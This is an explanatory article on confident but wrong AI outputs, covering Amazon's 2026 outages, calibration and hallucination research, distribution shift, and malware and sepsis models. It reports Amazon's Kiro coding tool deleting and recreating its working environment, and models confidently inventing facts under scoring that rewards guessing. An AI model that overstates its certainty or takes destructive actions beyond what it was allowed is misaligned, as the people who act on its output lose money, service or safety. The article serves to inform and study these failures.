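# Confident but wrong AI outputs: how they cause harm without an attack, and when a person should check them

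## What does it mean for an AI output to do harm when nothing has been hacked?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system can cause harm while working as installed, even if nobody has broken into it or tampered with it. It might produce computer code, a summary, a verdict on a security alert or a match between two faces. If the output is wrong but its wording or a numerical score presents it as certain, it is a confident error. The error causes harm when a person or another program acts on it before anyone catches it.

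In March 2026, Amazon's online store had several outages within about a week. In the worst, on March 5, shoppers could not check out, see prices or open their accounts, and users filed more than 22,000 reports with the outage tracker Downdetector, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*. Amazon later said that one of the outages, which it did not identify, involved an engineer who followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

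The most likely candidate is a smaller disruption on March 2, when Amazon's store showed wrong delivery times at checkout. NDTV, summarizing internal documents obtained by Business Insider, reports that Amazon's AI coding assistant, Q, helped trigger the disruption, which led to about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders. The March 5 outage lost far more orders, 6.3 million, but according to the same documents it resulted from a change that went live without the formal documentation and approval process. That account gives no reason to blame AI advice for the larger loss.

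### What Amazon and the Financial Times dispute

The Financial Times and Amazon disagree, first, about how many incidents involved AI. The newspaper's article *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quoted a briefing note for a March 10 meeting of retail engineers. The note described a "trend of incidents" in recent months and listed among their features "Gen-AI assisted changes" and a "high blast radius", engineers' slang for damage that spreads well beyond the original fault. Someone deleted the reference to AI before the meeting, according to later Financial Times reporting summarized in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools "in any way", that none involved AI-written code, and that its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), had no part in them.

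These claims conflict less than they seem to. Amazon was counting outages from a single week, while the briefing note covered a pattern going back to the third quarter of 2025 and did not specify which incidents the meeting would discuss. There could have been one AI-related outage that week in March and several in the preceding months. The deleted line suggests that somebody inside the company suspected a wider problem, but it was an entry in a draft list of contributing factors, not the result of an investigation.

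The other dispute is over approvals. The Financial Times reported that Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of the store's technology, wanted senior engineers to sign off on any AI-assisted change by junior and mid-level colleagues. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) made the same claim in its headline. Amazon says the claim is false, but the internal documents describe a 90-day "code safety reset" covering roughly 335 systems that directly affect shoppers. According to NDTV's account of the rules, engineers must have two people review their work, record the change in an approval tool and pass automated reliability checks.

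As reported, those rules depend on which system an engineer is changing, not on whether AI helped. Amazon could therefore have tightened its approvals substantially without adopting any rule about AI, and both the documents and the denial would be accurate. Consistent with this reading, Amazon's statement in Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* denies only that every AI-assisted change now needs a senior engineer's approval.

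### Five steps from input to harm

Even on Amazon's own, narrower account, the incident followed a sequence that recurs in very different settings. The input was a wiki page that no longer matched the systems it described. The tool's output was advice based on that page. The engineer accepted the advice, then acted on it, and the action harmed the store and its customers.

Having an engineer in this chain did not stop the error. Amazon's account does not include the wording of the advice or describe what the engineer did to check it, so nobody outside the company can tell how certain the advice sounded or how careless it was to follow it.

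Amazon concludes that the cause was "unrelated to AI" and that its systems had let a user's error spread too far. Amazon has a point, since an engineer could have made the same mistake by reading the stale page directly, and a retail platform that can lose so many orders to one mistake has a weakness, whatever caused the mistake. But someone who opens an old page may notice its date or a reference to a retired system, and an AI tool's answer based on that page can omit those clues. Calling the event a user error addresses only one of the things that contributed to it.

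People could have stopped or limited the damage at several points. Staff could have corrected or removed the page. The tool's designers could have made it show the source and its date beside the advice. The engineer could have compared the advice with the live system, a second engineer could have reviewed the change, and a gradual rollout could have confined the damage to a few customers. Amazon says it has since updated its internal guidance. The reported reset applies at a later point, between accepting the advice and acting on it.

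Sometimes an output takes effect without a person first deciding whether to accept it, an arrangement called an automated flow. The Financial Times reported that in December 2025 engineers allowed Amazon's AI coding tool Kiro to make certain changes, and the tool deleted and recreated the environment it was working in. A cost calculator for AWS customers was out of service for 13 hours. Amazon described the event as extremely limited, affecting one service in parts of mainland China. It also argued that misconfigured access controls can cause trouble with any developer tool, and it made peer review mandatory for access to production systems, which customers use. People had decided in advance what Kiro was allowed to do, but they had not decided on this particular deletion.

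### Ordinary error and system compromise

None of this required an attacker. A system compromise is deliberate interference with an AI system, whether by intrusion, by poisoning its training data, or by planting instructions in material it will read. If a malicious employee had edited the wiki to mislead the tool, the remaining four steps might have looked the same, and only the cause of the wrong input would have been different.

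A model's mistake can also help an attacker when nobody has hacked the model. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre, a government body, gives the example of a user who asks a language model about a suspicious email and is confidently told that it looks safe. A criminal sent the email, but if the model simply misjudged it, the answer is an ordinary error and not a sign that the model was compromised.

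The distinction between an attack and an ordinary error matters most after something goes wrong. Investigators of a break-in look for the intruder, close the route they used and restore what was there before. After an ordinary error there is no intruder to find, and restoring the system brings the fault back. Security monitoring is little help because it detects signs such as strange logins, malicious software or data leaving the network, and an engineer making a permitted change from their own account produces none of these.

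Ordinary errors can also repeat. Any engineer who asks the same tool the same question while it still draws on the same outdated page may get the same bad advice. Language models vary their answers somewhat, but a faulty source or a fault in the model itself makes similar errors likely in every copy. Unlike a mistaken human expert, who misleads only the people who consult them, a widely installed model with such a fault misleads people in many places at once, and they may not know about one another.

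The distinction between mistaken and manipulated outputs matters less for prevention. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre advises organizations not to let a model's responses automatically trigger payments, emails, scripts or security changes without checks. It says this limits the damage from both kinds of output.

### How official definitions treat it

Traditional cybersecurity definitions mostly leave out ordinary error. One definition in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which NIST traces to federal statute, describes an incident as an occurrence that jeopardizes the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or an information system "without lawful authority". Breaches of law, security policy or acceptable-use policy also count. Amazon's engineer presumably had the authority to make the change, so the first part of the definition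 does not apply, and following bad advice does not necessarily violate any policy. Skipping a required approval, as someone reportedly did before the March 5 outage, might qualify, but only if the approval was part of a security procedure.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) starts from harm instead. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event in which the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm. The harm may be to health, the operation of critical infrastructure, human and other legal rights, property, communities or the environment. Use includes unintentional misuse, and harm to property includes an organization's financial losses. The Amazon case meets this definition even though an engineer played a part in it, because the harm can be indirect. If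 the engineer had spotted the bad advice just in time, the event would have been a near miss, which the OECD classes as an AI hazard.

NIST has begun to move in the same direction. At a workshop in May 2026, Raunak and Cihon (2026) proposed two categories in *AI Incident Management*, and they plan separate guidance for each. One covers attacks on AI systems, and the other covers harm from AI use or failure "aside from compromise of security properties". Examples in the second category include hallucinations, which are false statements that a model generates as if they were fact. This category still fits confident errors awkwardly because it also includes criminals' deliberate use of a working model. The planned guidance concentrates on national security and public safety, so an outage at a shop or one person's wrongful arrest might not get much attention. These are still proposals, and NIST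 says the workshop's results will inform future guidelines.

The OECD's record of the Amazon case shows how easily an AI-written account can present disputed claims as fact. The entry in the OECD's public monitor of AI incidents, *AI-Assisted Code Changes Cause Major Outages at Amazon* (2026), attributes the outages to inadequate review of AI-generated code and includes AWS among the services that failed. Amazon denies both claims. The Financial Times had reported problems at AWS, but as separate incidents. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, language models classify the news reports and write the summaries when an event enters the database, and the OECD does not independently verify the information from news outlets. The entry is labelled "AI generated" but expresses no doubt about its claims.

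### Missed detections, false alarms, precision and recall

Many AI systems sort cases rather than give advice. They decide whether a security alert is a real attack, or whether a face belongs to a wanted person. Each decision has four possible outcomes. The table uses invented numbers for a system that examines 10,000 alerts, of which 100 are real attacks.

| | System flags the case | System passes the case |
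|---|---|---|
| **Real case** | Correct detection: 90 | Missed detection (false negative): 10 |
| **Harmless case** | False alarm (false positive): 180 | Correct pass: 9,720 |

Recall is the share of real cases that the system flags, here 90 out of 100, or 90 percent. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real, here 90 out of 270, or one in three. Overall accuracy is not very informative when real cases are rare. This system classifies 98 percent of all alerts correctly, but a system that flagged nothing would classify 99 percent correctly.

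Raising either precision or recall usually lowers the other. If the operator lowers the score at which the system raises a flag, it might catch 98 of the 100 attacks but also flag 1,000 harmless alerts. Recall rises to 98 percent, while precision falls to about 9 percent. Which setting is better depends on how much harm each mistake does and who suffers it. A missed attack may let an intruder stay in a network for months. A false alarm about a person can become a false accusation if others treat it as evidence of wrongdoing.

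Neither measure shows how far to trust a particular output. A score of 95 percent on a single match indicates a 95 percent chance that the match is right only if the system is well calibrated, meaning that about 95 percent of the matches with that score are right.

### Validation and sign-off

A high-impact output is one that can seriously harm a person's liberty, health, income or rights, or an essential system, if it is wrong and someone acts on it. Its impact depends as much on where it is used as on what it contains. The same wrong advice about a server setting is trivial on a test machine but expensive on a system that handles every customer's checkout. Amazon's reported reset follows this logic by singling out the systems whose failure would directly affect shoppers.

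Human validation is easy to confuse with sign-off. In validation, a person checks an output against evidence that does not come from the model and has the power to reject the output. Sign-off means only that a person approves the output, whether or not they have checked it against anything. The rule that the Financial Times attributed to Amazon would have guaranteed sign-off but not validation. A senior engineer might have tested each change properly, or might have read the AI tool's explanation, found it plausible and approved the change. An approval log would look the same in both cases. Sign-off does establish who is responsible, and it slows things down, which may be useful. But it does little to prevent automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with less checking than the evidence warrants.

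Validation can also fail if the independent evidence is bad. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre sensibly recommends opening the original document instead of relying on an AI summary, which would reveal whether a tool had misread its source. But in Amazon's case the original document was the outdated wiki, so an engineer who looked it up might have found that it matched the tool's output. To catch the error, the engineer needed to check that output against the system as it stood that day.

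## Why does a model sound sure when it is wrong?

People often decide whether to check an answer by how sure it sounds. This is unreliable with language models, partly because "confidence" can mean three different things.

Fluent wording is the kind of confidence every user sees. A model can write, without hedging, that a setting is 30 seconds, as a manual would. A stated percentage is a number the model writes when someone asks how sure it is. An internal probability is a number the model computes while generating text, and most users never see it.

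A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and picks one. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability that the model would produce those exact words, which is not the probability that the answer is true. If a true answer has twenty natural phrasings, each phrasing may have a low probability.

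Researchers can avoid this problem by asking a question with very few possible answers. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) have a model answer a question and then ask it whether the answer is correct, yes or no. Their confidence score is the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No".

Fluent wording is the least informative of the three, because a false sentence can be as well formed as a true one. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked three popular models for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each gave a plausible but incorrect title and the wrong year, and two also named the wrong university, but nothing in the phrasing would have warned a reader.

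### Calibration and how to measure it

Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 90 percent confidence and 70 of them are right. A well-calibrated model would have got 90 right, so this one is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

Real answers come with many different confidence levels, so researchers sort them into groups, or bins, and average the gaps. The result is the expected calibration error (ECE):

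ECE = sum over all bins of (answers in the bin ÷ all answers) × |share right − average confidence|

If the 100 answers above were the whole test, the ECE would be 1 × |0.70 − 0.90| = 0.20. If the test also included 300 answers at 60 percent confidence, 180 of them right, that bin would have no gap, and the ECE for all 400 answers would fall to 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.05. The overall figure looks good, but the model would still be wrong in 30 percent of its most confident answers, the ones people are least likely to check.

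The formula also counts a gap the same way whether confidence is too high or too low. To tell which, researchers subtract the share of right answers from the average confidence. A positive result means overconfidence.

Even perfectly calibrated confidence scores may not help anyone find the errors. A model that gives every answer a score of 70 percent, and is right 70 percent of the time, has an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero, but its scores don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. AUROC measures how well scores do this. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means every right answer scores higher than every wrong one.

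### Why training and tests reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues trace a model's false statements to pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns to reproduce the patterns of a huge body of text. They start with a simpler task, sorting statements into valid ones and errors. Any language model can be used to do this roughly, by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability and as an error otherwise. If this sorting often fails, the model must also generate errors often. The rate of generated errors is at least twice the rate of sorting mistakes, leaving aside two correction terms that are usually small.

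Sorting is easy where there is a pattern to learn, as in spelling, but hard for arbitrary facts such as birthdays, where knowing a thousand dates does not help with the next one. Mathematically, if 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least roughly 20 percent of birthdays wrong. This is because the number of facts that appear once indicates how many others never appeared. For those missing birthdays, the model has learned what a sentence about a birthday looks like, but not the date.

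This result holds even if every sentence in the training text is true. Errors are still avoidable, because a system could look up answers in a database and otherwise reply "I don't know". In principle, developers could train a model to do the same during post-training, the later stages of training, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this.

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model might reliably answer 60 out of 100 questions and have a one-in-four chance of guessing each of the other 40 correctly. A version that says "I don't know" to those 40 scores 60, while a version that guesses scores about 70 but also gives about 30 wrong answers. A developer who chooses between them by score will choose the version that guesses.

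The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is a penalty tied to a confidence threshold, t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the chance of being right is p, the expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero when p(1 − t) is greater than (1 − p)t. Multiplying out gives p − pt > t − pt, so answering raises the expected score only when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 50 percent, 3 at 75 percent (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3), and 9 at 90 percent. With a 3-point penalty, the guessing model in the example would score 70 − 90 = −20, while the one that declined would still score 60.

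Setting t to zero removes the penalty for wrong answers and brings back the usual scoring. The expected score from answering is then p, the probability of being right, so a model with any chance of being right scores higher on average by answering than by saying "I don't know".

Kalai and colleagues checked the scoring rules of ten popular tests. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit at most. This is good evidence of an incentive to guess rather than admit not knowing. But that incentive is a better explanation for why models answer at all than for why they sound sure, because multiple-choice tests score only the letter, so "probably B" and "definitely B" earn the same credit.

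### What training on rewards does to confidence

Post-training usually includes reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, receives a score for each and becomes more likely to produce the kind that scored well. The scores often come from a reward model, a separate program that imitates human ratings. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) identified reward models as a potential cause of overconfidence. Reward models often favor confident responses whether or not the content is right, according to a summary of that work in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026). That bias would explain the model's confident tone, which test scoring does not explain.

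Xie and colleagues describe a more general mechanism, which works even if the rewards are accurate. Suppose the training data can show only that answer A is right 60 percent of the time and answer B 40 percent. Pretraining pushes the model's probabilities toward 60 and 40, which is good calibration. But a model that picks A and B at those rates will be right only 52 percent of the time, while one that always picks A will be right 60 percent of the time. Rewards therefore push the probability of A toward 100 percent, although the evidence for A has not improved.

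The measurements mostly fit this account. An OpenAI chart reprinted by Kalai and colleagues shows that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared six openly available models before and after post-training, using exam questions from 57 subjects. On average, post-training raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points but also raised the ECE by 0.131. The increase in ECE varied widely between models. It rose from 0.057 to 0.080 for the largest Llama 3.1 model they tested, and from 0.062 to 0.384 for the smallest Gemma 3 model. Because post-training mixes several methods, this comparison cannot show how much of the increase comes from rewards.

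Xie and colleagues tried to separate the effects of the methods. They took a small model, Qwen3-4B, that had already been through reinforcement learning and had an ECE of 0.163. Further training on examples of correct answers, with no rewards, cut it to 0.034. Further reinforcement learning cut it only to 0.135, a slight improvement that they attribute to the model's higher accuracy. The experiment shows that training on examples can repair calibration, but it does not directly show rewards harming it. The repair may also not extend to other tasks, since the training data covered the same seven tasks as the tests.

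### Overconfidence is worst on hard questions

People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in 11 models from 2024 and 2025. Across six sets of questions, the models' stated confidence averaged 88 percent, but 79 percent of their answers were right.

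The researchers built a test called LifeEval to vary difficulty without changing the type of question. A typical item gives a person's sex and an age they have already reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US government life tables supply the true probability. Guessing within 20 years is easy for a man who is already 80, but guessing within one year is hard for anyone.

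With the one-year margin, the models' average stated confidence was 34.2 percent, while the true probability was 9.6 percent. With the 20-year margin, their stated confidence was 80.5 percent and the true probability was 92.0 percent. Their confidence rose with the wider margin, but by much less than the true probability did. Average overconfidence therefore depends heavily on how many hard questions a test contains.

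Reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, did much better, with an average ECE of 0.037 on LifeEval against 0.150 for ordinary chat models. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro stated 53.4 percent confidence on average and scored 53.8 percent, whereas Claude Haiku 3, a small chat model from Anthropic, stated 79.8 percent and scored 53.0 percent. LifeEval may overstate the advantage of reasoning models, though, because a model that has seen the life tables in training can work out the answer.

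Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, however, found no consistent benefit from making a model reason more about less familiar numbers. They asked 11 models 400 questions about health, personality and jobs, such as what percentage of Germans are extremely conscientious. Each model had to give an estimate and a range that would contain the true value 95 percent of the time. The ranges contained it 9 to 44 percent of the time, depending on the model and its settings, and larger models did better.

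The two results are compatible, since Michael and colleagues compared different models, while Hobor and colleagues changed a setting on the same models. A reasoning model may be better calibrated because of how its developer trained it, not because it spends longer on each question.

Hobor and colleagues corrected most of the overconfidence afterwards with a statistical method called conformal prediction. They used 30 percent of the questions to measure how far the true values lay from each model's estimates, relative to the width of its ranges, then widened the ranges for the remaining questions to match. Coverage rose close to 95 percent in most cases. The method requires similar questions with known answers, and it makes the ranges more reliable but doesn't improve the estimates.

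### Models rate their own answers higher

Results from Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that asking a model whether it is sure, a natural response to a doubtful answer, is a biased check. They showed the same six models an exam question with a proposed answer and asked each model how confident it was that the answer was right. The same answer appeared as the model's own reply in one version and as part of the user's message in the other.

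Models were more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own. The average difference was 16 percentage points when the researchers read internal probabilities, 18 when they asked for a percentage, and 27 when they asked for a phrase from "very low" to "very high". In one large model, the effect was close to zero on two of these measures.

Presenting the answer as the user's also improved calibration, and anyone can do that without retraining a model. But the test asked about all four options for each question, and three of the four were wrong. On such a test, lowering an overconfident model's confidence in every option will reduce its expected calibration error (ECE), so the improvement does not show that the lower scores are better at distinguishing wrong answers from right ones.

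### When stated confidence carries no signal

In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) tested whether six models could match short texts to their writers' ages and genders. Three students, aged 17, 28 and 45, had written answers by hand to a question asking what happiness is and whether they were happy. The 17-year-old's answer was formal and cautious, while the 45-year-old wrote about hockey tickets. Each model had to give a confidence from 0 to 100 for each match. Lee ran 1,081 sessions, varying the order of the texts and the instructions around them.

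The first two columns of numbers below come from sessions with no background information about the texts. The correlation covers four versions of the matching task, and a positive value means confidence was higher on right answers.

| Model | Matches right | Average stated confidence | Correlation of confidence with being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | +0.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | −0.14 |
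| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | −0.02 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | −0.21 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 25% | 86% | −0.27 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | +0.02 |

Only Claude Fable 5's confidence was higher on correct answers, and only weakly. GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 showed no detectable relationship between confidence and correctness. For the other three models, confidence was higher on wrong answers. Someone who knew this in advance could treat a high confidence number as a warning, but a user would have no reason to read it that way.

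GPT-5.6 Sol is an example of why calibration alone is not enough. Its average confidence nearly equaled its accuracy, but its confidence in a particular match did not predict whether that match was right.

This experiment is narrow because it uses only three texts on one topic. Lee chose them because their style misleads, so confident mistakes are to be expected. The three matches in a session also depend on one another, which makes the weaker correlations less certain than they appear. The results show that stated confidence can fail completely when a misleading clue makes the wrong answer look obvious, but not how often that happens in ordinary use.

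### Signals that do carry information

On ordinary questions, internal probabilities are better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Xie and colleagues tested five openly available models on seven standard tasks, including trivia, school mathematics and news classification. Each model's average AUROC was between 0.75 and 0.81, which means that a randomly chosen right answer scored higher than a randomly chosen wrong one about 75% to 81% of the time.

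The scores are still hard to use as they stand because training has pushed most of them close to 0 or 1. On trivia questions, about 25 percent of Qwen3-4B's answers scored below 0.1 and about 69 percent scored 0.9 or more, leaving only 6 percent in between, but only 54 percent of the answers were right. After the repair described above, roughly four in five scores fell in the middle range.

Another limit of internal probabilities is that some companies do not give customers access to them. Michael and colleagues found that these probabilities can also mislead when a model reasons in writing before it answers. Once the model has written that the answer should be C, the letter C is almost certain to come next, whether or not the reasoning was sound.

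Repeated sampling, which needs no access to a model's internals, means asking the same question several times and checking whether the answers agree. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, with an instruction to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates. Each could pass for a fact on its own, but the disagreement shows that the model was guessing. More refined versions of this method group answers by meaning first, so that two phrasings of the same answer count as agreement.

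The method takes more computation because each check requires several answers. It also misses errors the model makes consistently, because it measures only whether the answers agree. When asked how many times the letter D occurs in "DEEPSEEK", the same model answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials, though the right answer is 1. Asking again is also unlikely to expose a faulty source, such as Amazon's outdated wiki page.

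Newer models can also be better at signaling doubt. On Lee's matching task, OpenAI's GPT-4o from 2024 was overconfident by 60 percentage points, and GPT-5.6 Sol, released about two years later, by 1 point. GPT-4o never declined to answer, while GPT-5.6 Sol declined in 15 sessions, sometimes with the explanation that nobody can reliably infer age or gender from an anonymous writing sample. DeepSeek V4 is also recent but was as overconfident as GPT-4o, so the improvement seems to depend on what a developer trains for.

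### How often leading models get facts wrong

Published error rates vary widely, mainly because tests use different questions and count different things. On prompts designed to resemble real ChatGPT conversations, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Thinking got about 0.8 percent of its claims wrong, and 5.8 percent of its responses contained at least one major error, according to Aigazine, a news site summarizing OpenAI's own report. Aigazine also reports a "hallucination rate" of about 89 percent for the later GPT-5.4 on AA-Omniscience, a demanding quiz.

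The second figure, the 89 percent hallucination rate, covers only the questions that GPT-5.4 did not answer correctly, which were about half of the total. On 89 percent of those, the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining. Out of 100 questions, it answered about 50 correctly and 45 incorrectly, and declined about 5. The quiz deliberately includes many questions that a model cannot answer, so it tests models at the edge of their knowledge. The ChatGPT-style test is closer to everyday use.

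A model can know more facts than others and still be prone to guessing when it doesn't know the answer. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude Fable 5 ranked first for factual recall on the AA-Omniscience benchmark but only 15th for avoiding wrong answers when it did not have the right one. A model like this gives fewer wrong answers than a less knowledgeable one that guesses just as readily, but it may still invent facts it doesn't know.

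Anthropic's system cards, which describe how the company tested its models, show the same trade-off. Claude Mythos 5.1 declines factual questions less often than Mythos 5 did, and Anthropic says it gives more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score is slightly lower. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of an earlier Anthropic card, explains that the company calculates this score by subtracting wrong answers from right ones. Each wrong answer therefore loses one point, so guessing raises the expected score only when confidence is above 50 percent. For another model, Opus 5, Anthropic reports "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently stated an answer despite being unsure of it.

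OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) takes a different approach and reports hallucination tests on cases that users had flagged. Such cases help check whether a new model repeats known kinds of mistake. But users flag conversations that went wrong, so the error rate on them is a poor guide to how often errors occur in ordinary conversations. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Fortune (2026) that the card does not always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations.

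None of these rates is for GPT-6.2, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, the strongest public models in December 2026. Older figures are a poor guide to these models because a new release can have a higher error rate than the one before it. On OpenAI's ChatGPT-style test, the share of wrong claims rose from 1.1 percent for GPT-5 Thinking to 1.5 percent for GPT-5.1 Thinking, then fell to 0.8 percent for GPT-5.2 Thinking.

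## How do unusual inputs and changed conditions cause errors?

A model's error rate describes its performance on test data. In use, the software, patients or cameras may differ from those in the test, but the model usually stays the same. Researchers call this difference in the data "distribution shift".

### Three ways conditions can change

Let X stand for an input, such as a photograph or a patient's record, and Y for the right answer. The probability of meeting a particular pair of the two can be split up in two ways:

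P(X,Y) = P(Y|X) × P(X) = P(X|Y) × P(Y)

P(Y|X) is the probability of the answer Y given the input X. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a paper on software that tracks what students know, classifies shifts by which part of this equation changes.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes, but P(Y|X) stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model that was trained on daytime images and is then used at night. The correct label for a pedestrian is the same in the dark, but the model wasn't trained on dark images.

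In label shift, the base rate P(Y) changes but P(X|Y) stays the same. The invented alert system from earlier examined 10,000 alerts and flagged 90 of the 100 real attacks, along with 180 harmless alerts. If only 10 of the next 10,000 alerts are real attacks, it will catch 9 and flag about 182 harmless ones. Its recall is still 90 percent, but its precision has fallen from 33 percent to about 5 percent, even though real attacks and harmless alerts each look the same as they did before.

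In concept shift, the relationship between inputs and correct outputs, P(Y|X), changes while the distribution of inputs, P(X), stays the same. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, mention the fifth edition of the American manual of psychiatric diagnoses, which created the category of autism spectrum disorder. This changed the correct diagnosis for some patients whose condition was the same as before. A model trained on the old categories would keep giving the old diagnoses with the same confidence.

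Real shifts often combine more than one type. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) notes that critics consider pure covariate shift and pure label shift too simple for many common tasks. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) shows that the usual definition of concept shift fails when new inputs lie outside the range of the old data. For example, if the training images include no night scenes, there is no old rule for night scenes to compare with the new one.

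### One odd input, or a missing fact

A shift in conditions affects many cases, but a single unusual input can also cause an error when general conditions stay the same. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) tested malware detectors on programs for many kinds of processor. The malicious test files for one processor type, LoongArch, were nearly identical copies of one program, so they were effectively a single sample. One model gave it a score of 0.85, enough to flag it at a loose threshold but not at a strict one. Several others scored it as harmless. A blurred photograph can cause similar errors in face matching.

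A person can deal with a single odd input by looking at it, but a change in conditions keeps affecting new cases until someone adjusts, retrains or withdraws the model.

Stale or missing context can cause errors even when the model and the case are both ordinary. The model lacks a fact it needs or has an outdated one, as with Amazon's wiki page. One example is the Epic Sepsis Model, hospital software that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. Its second version can't give a reliable score in the first hour of care without a blood count. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) found that 30 percent of sepsis cases at the University of Michigan met the criteria within that hour and without a blood count. Quicker blood tests would help these patients more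 than retraining the model on newer records.

### A malware detector that learned the wrong clue

Canale's main test of shift used 184,103 Windows program files, some malicious and some harmless. One model, MalConv, is a neural network that reads a file's raw bytes. Another, LightGBM, combines many decision trees and uses a prepared list of features describing the file's structure.

MalConv told malicious files from harmless ones almost perfectly when the software was built with familiar toolchains, the compilers and related tools that turn source code into a program. Its AUROC was 0.999993. At a threshold of 0.5, it missed 0.08 percent of the malware and sent 0.09 percent of the harmless files to a sandbox, an isolated environment for running suspicious programs.

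Canale had kept one family of harmless programs out of the training data. These were 3,634 files built with Microsoft's MSVC toolchain, including parts of Python, .NET and PowerShell. MalConv sent 29.9 percent of them to the sandbox and gave 18 percent a score above 0.999, so many of its errors were confident. Raising the threshold could not fix this, because any threshold strict enough to limit false alarms on these files to 1 percent would have missed all the malware.

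Suppose 100 of every 100,000 new programs at a company are malicious. If the harmless ones come from familiar toolchains, MalConv will send about 190 programs to the sandbox, and roughly half of those will be malicious. If the harmless ones all come from the unseen toolchain, it will send about 30,000, and only about 1 in 300 will be malicious. MalConv's AUROC in the second situation was 0.958, which might still look good.

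Canale concludes that MalConv had learned to recognize toolchains as much as malicious code. Compilers leave characteristic patterns in the programs they build, and the harmless training files came from a limited set of compilers. A model could do very well in training by treating those patterns as a sign of safety, and nothing in the training data would have penalized this shortcut. Even simple counts of how often each byte value occurs separated harmless from malicious files with an AUROC of 0.990, which suggests that the two were unusually easy to tell apart. MalConv read only the first 2 megabytes of each file, but a version that read whole files did no better on the unseen toolchain, sending 31 percent of the harmless files to the sandbox.

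LightGBM still had an AUROC of 0.9996 on the unseen toolchain and detected 99.2 percent of the malware. This is probably because the structural features it uses differ between malicious and harmless programs regardless of which compiler built them.

But structural features can also be shortcuts. In Canale's macOS data, 65 percent of the malicious training files were "universal" programs, which run on two kinds of processor, and none of the harmless files were. A model using header fields, the technical details at the start of a file, learned this difference and had an AUROC of 0.999 in validation. Only 17 percent of the newest malicious files were universal, and the model's AUROC fell to 0.54, barely better than chance. Counts of byte values worked much better here, with an AUROC of 0.978, so it is hard to know in advance which kind of feature will keep working.

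Changed conditions can cause missed detections as well as false alarms. In a simulated company, Canale tested a system that treats a program's first appearance as a warning sign. When staff installed 300 new harmless programs each working day, first appearances became common, and the system gave them less weight because it discounts frequent signs. The share of attacks using new malicious programs that it detected fell from 70 percent to 5 percent.

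### The Epic sepsis alert

Epic Systems, which sells medical records software, released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model regularly gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, and a score above the hospital's threshold triggers an alert.

In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published an external validation, a test by people other than the developer, of Epic's sepsis prediction model. The test covered 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of them with sepsis. The model missed 67 percent of the sepsis cases (1,709), even though it issued alerts for 18 percent of stays. Only about 12 percent of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Its AUROC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

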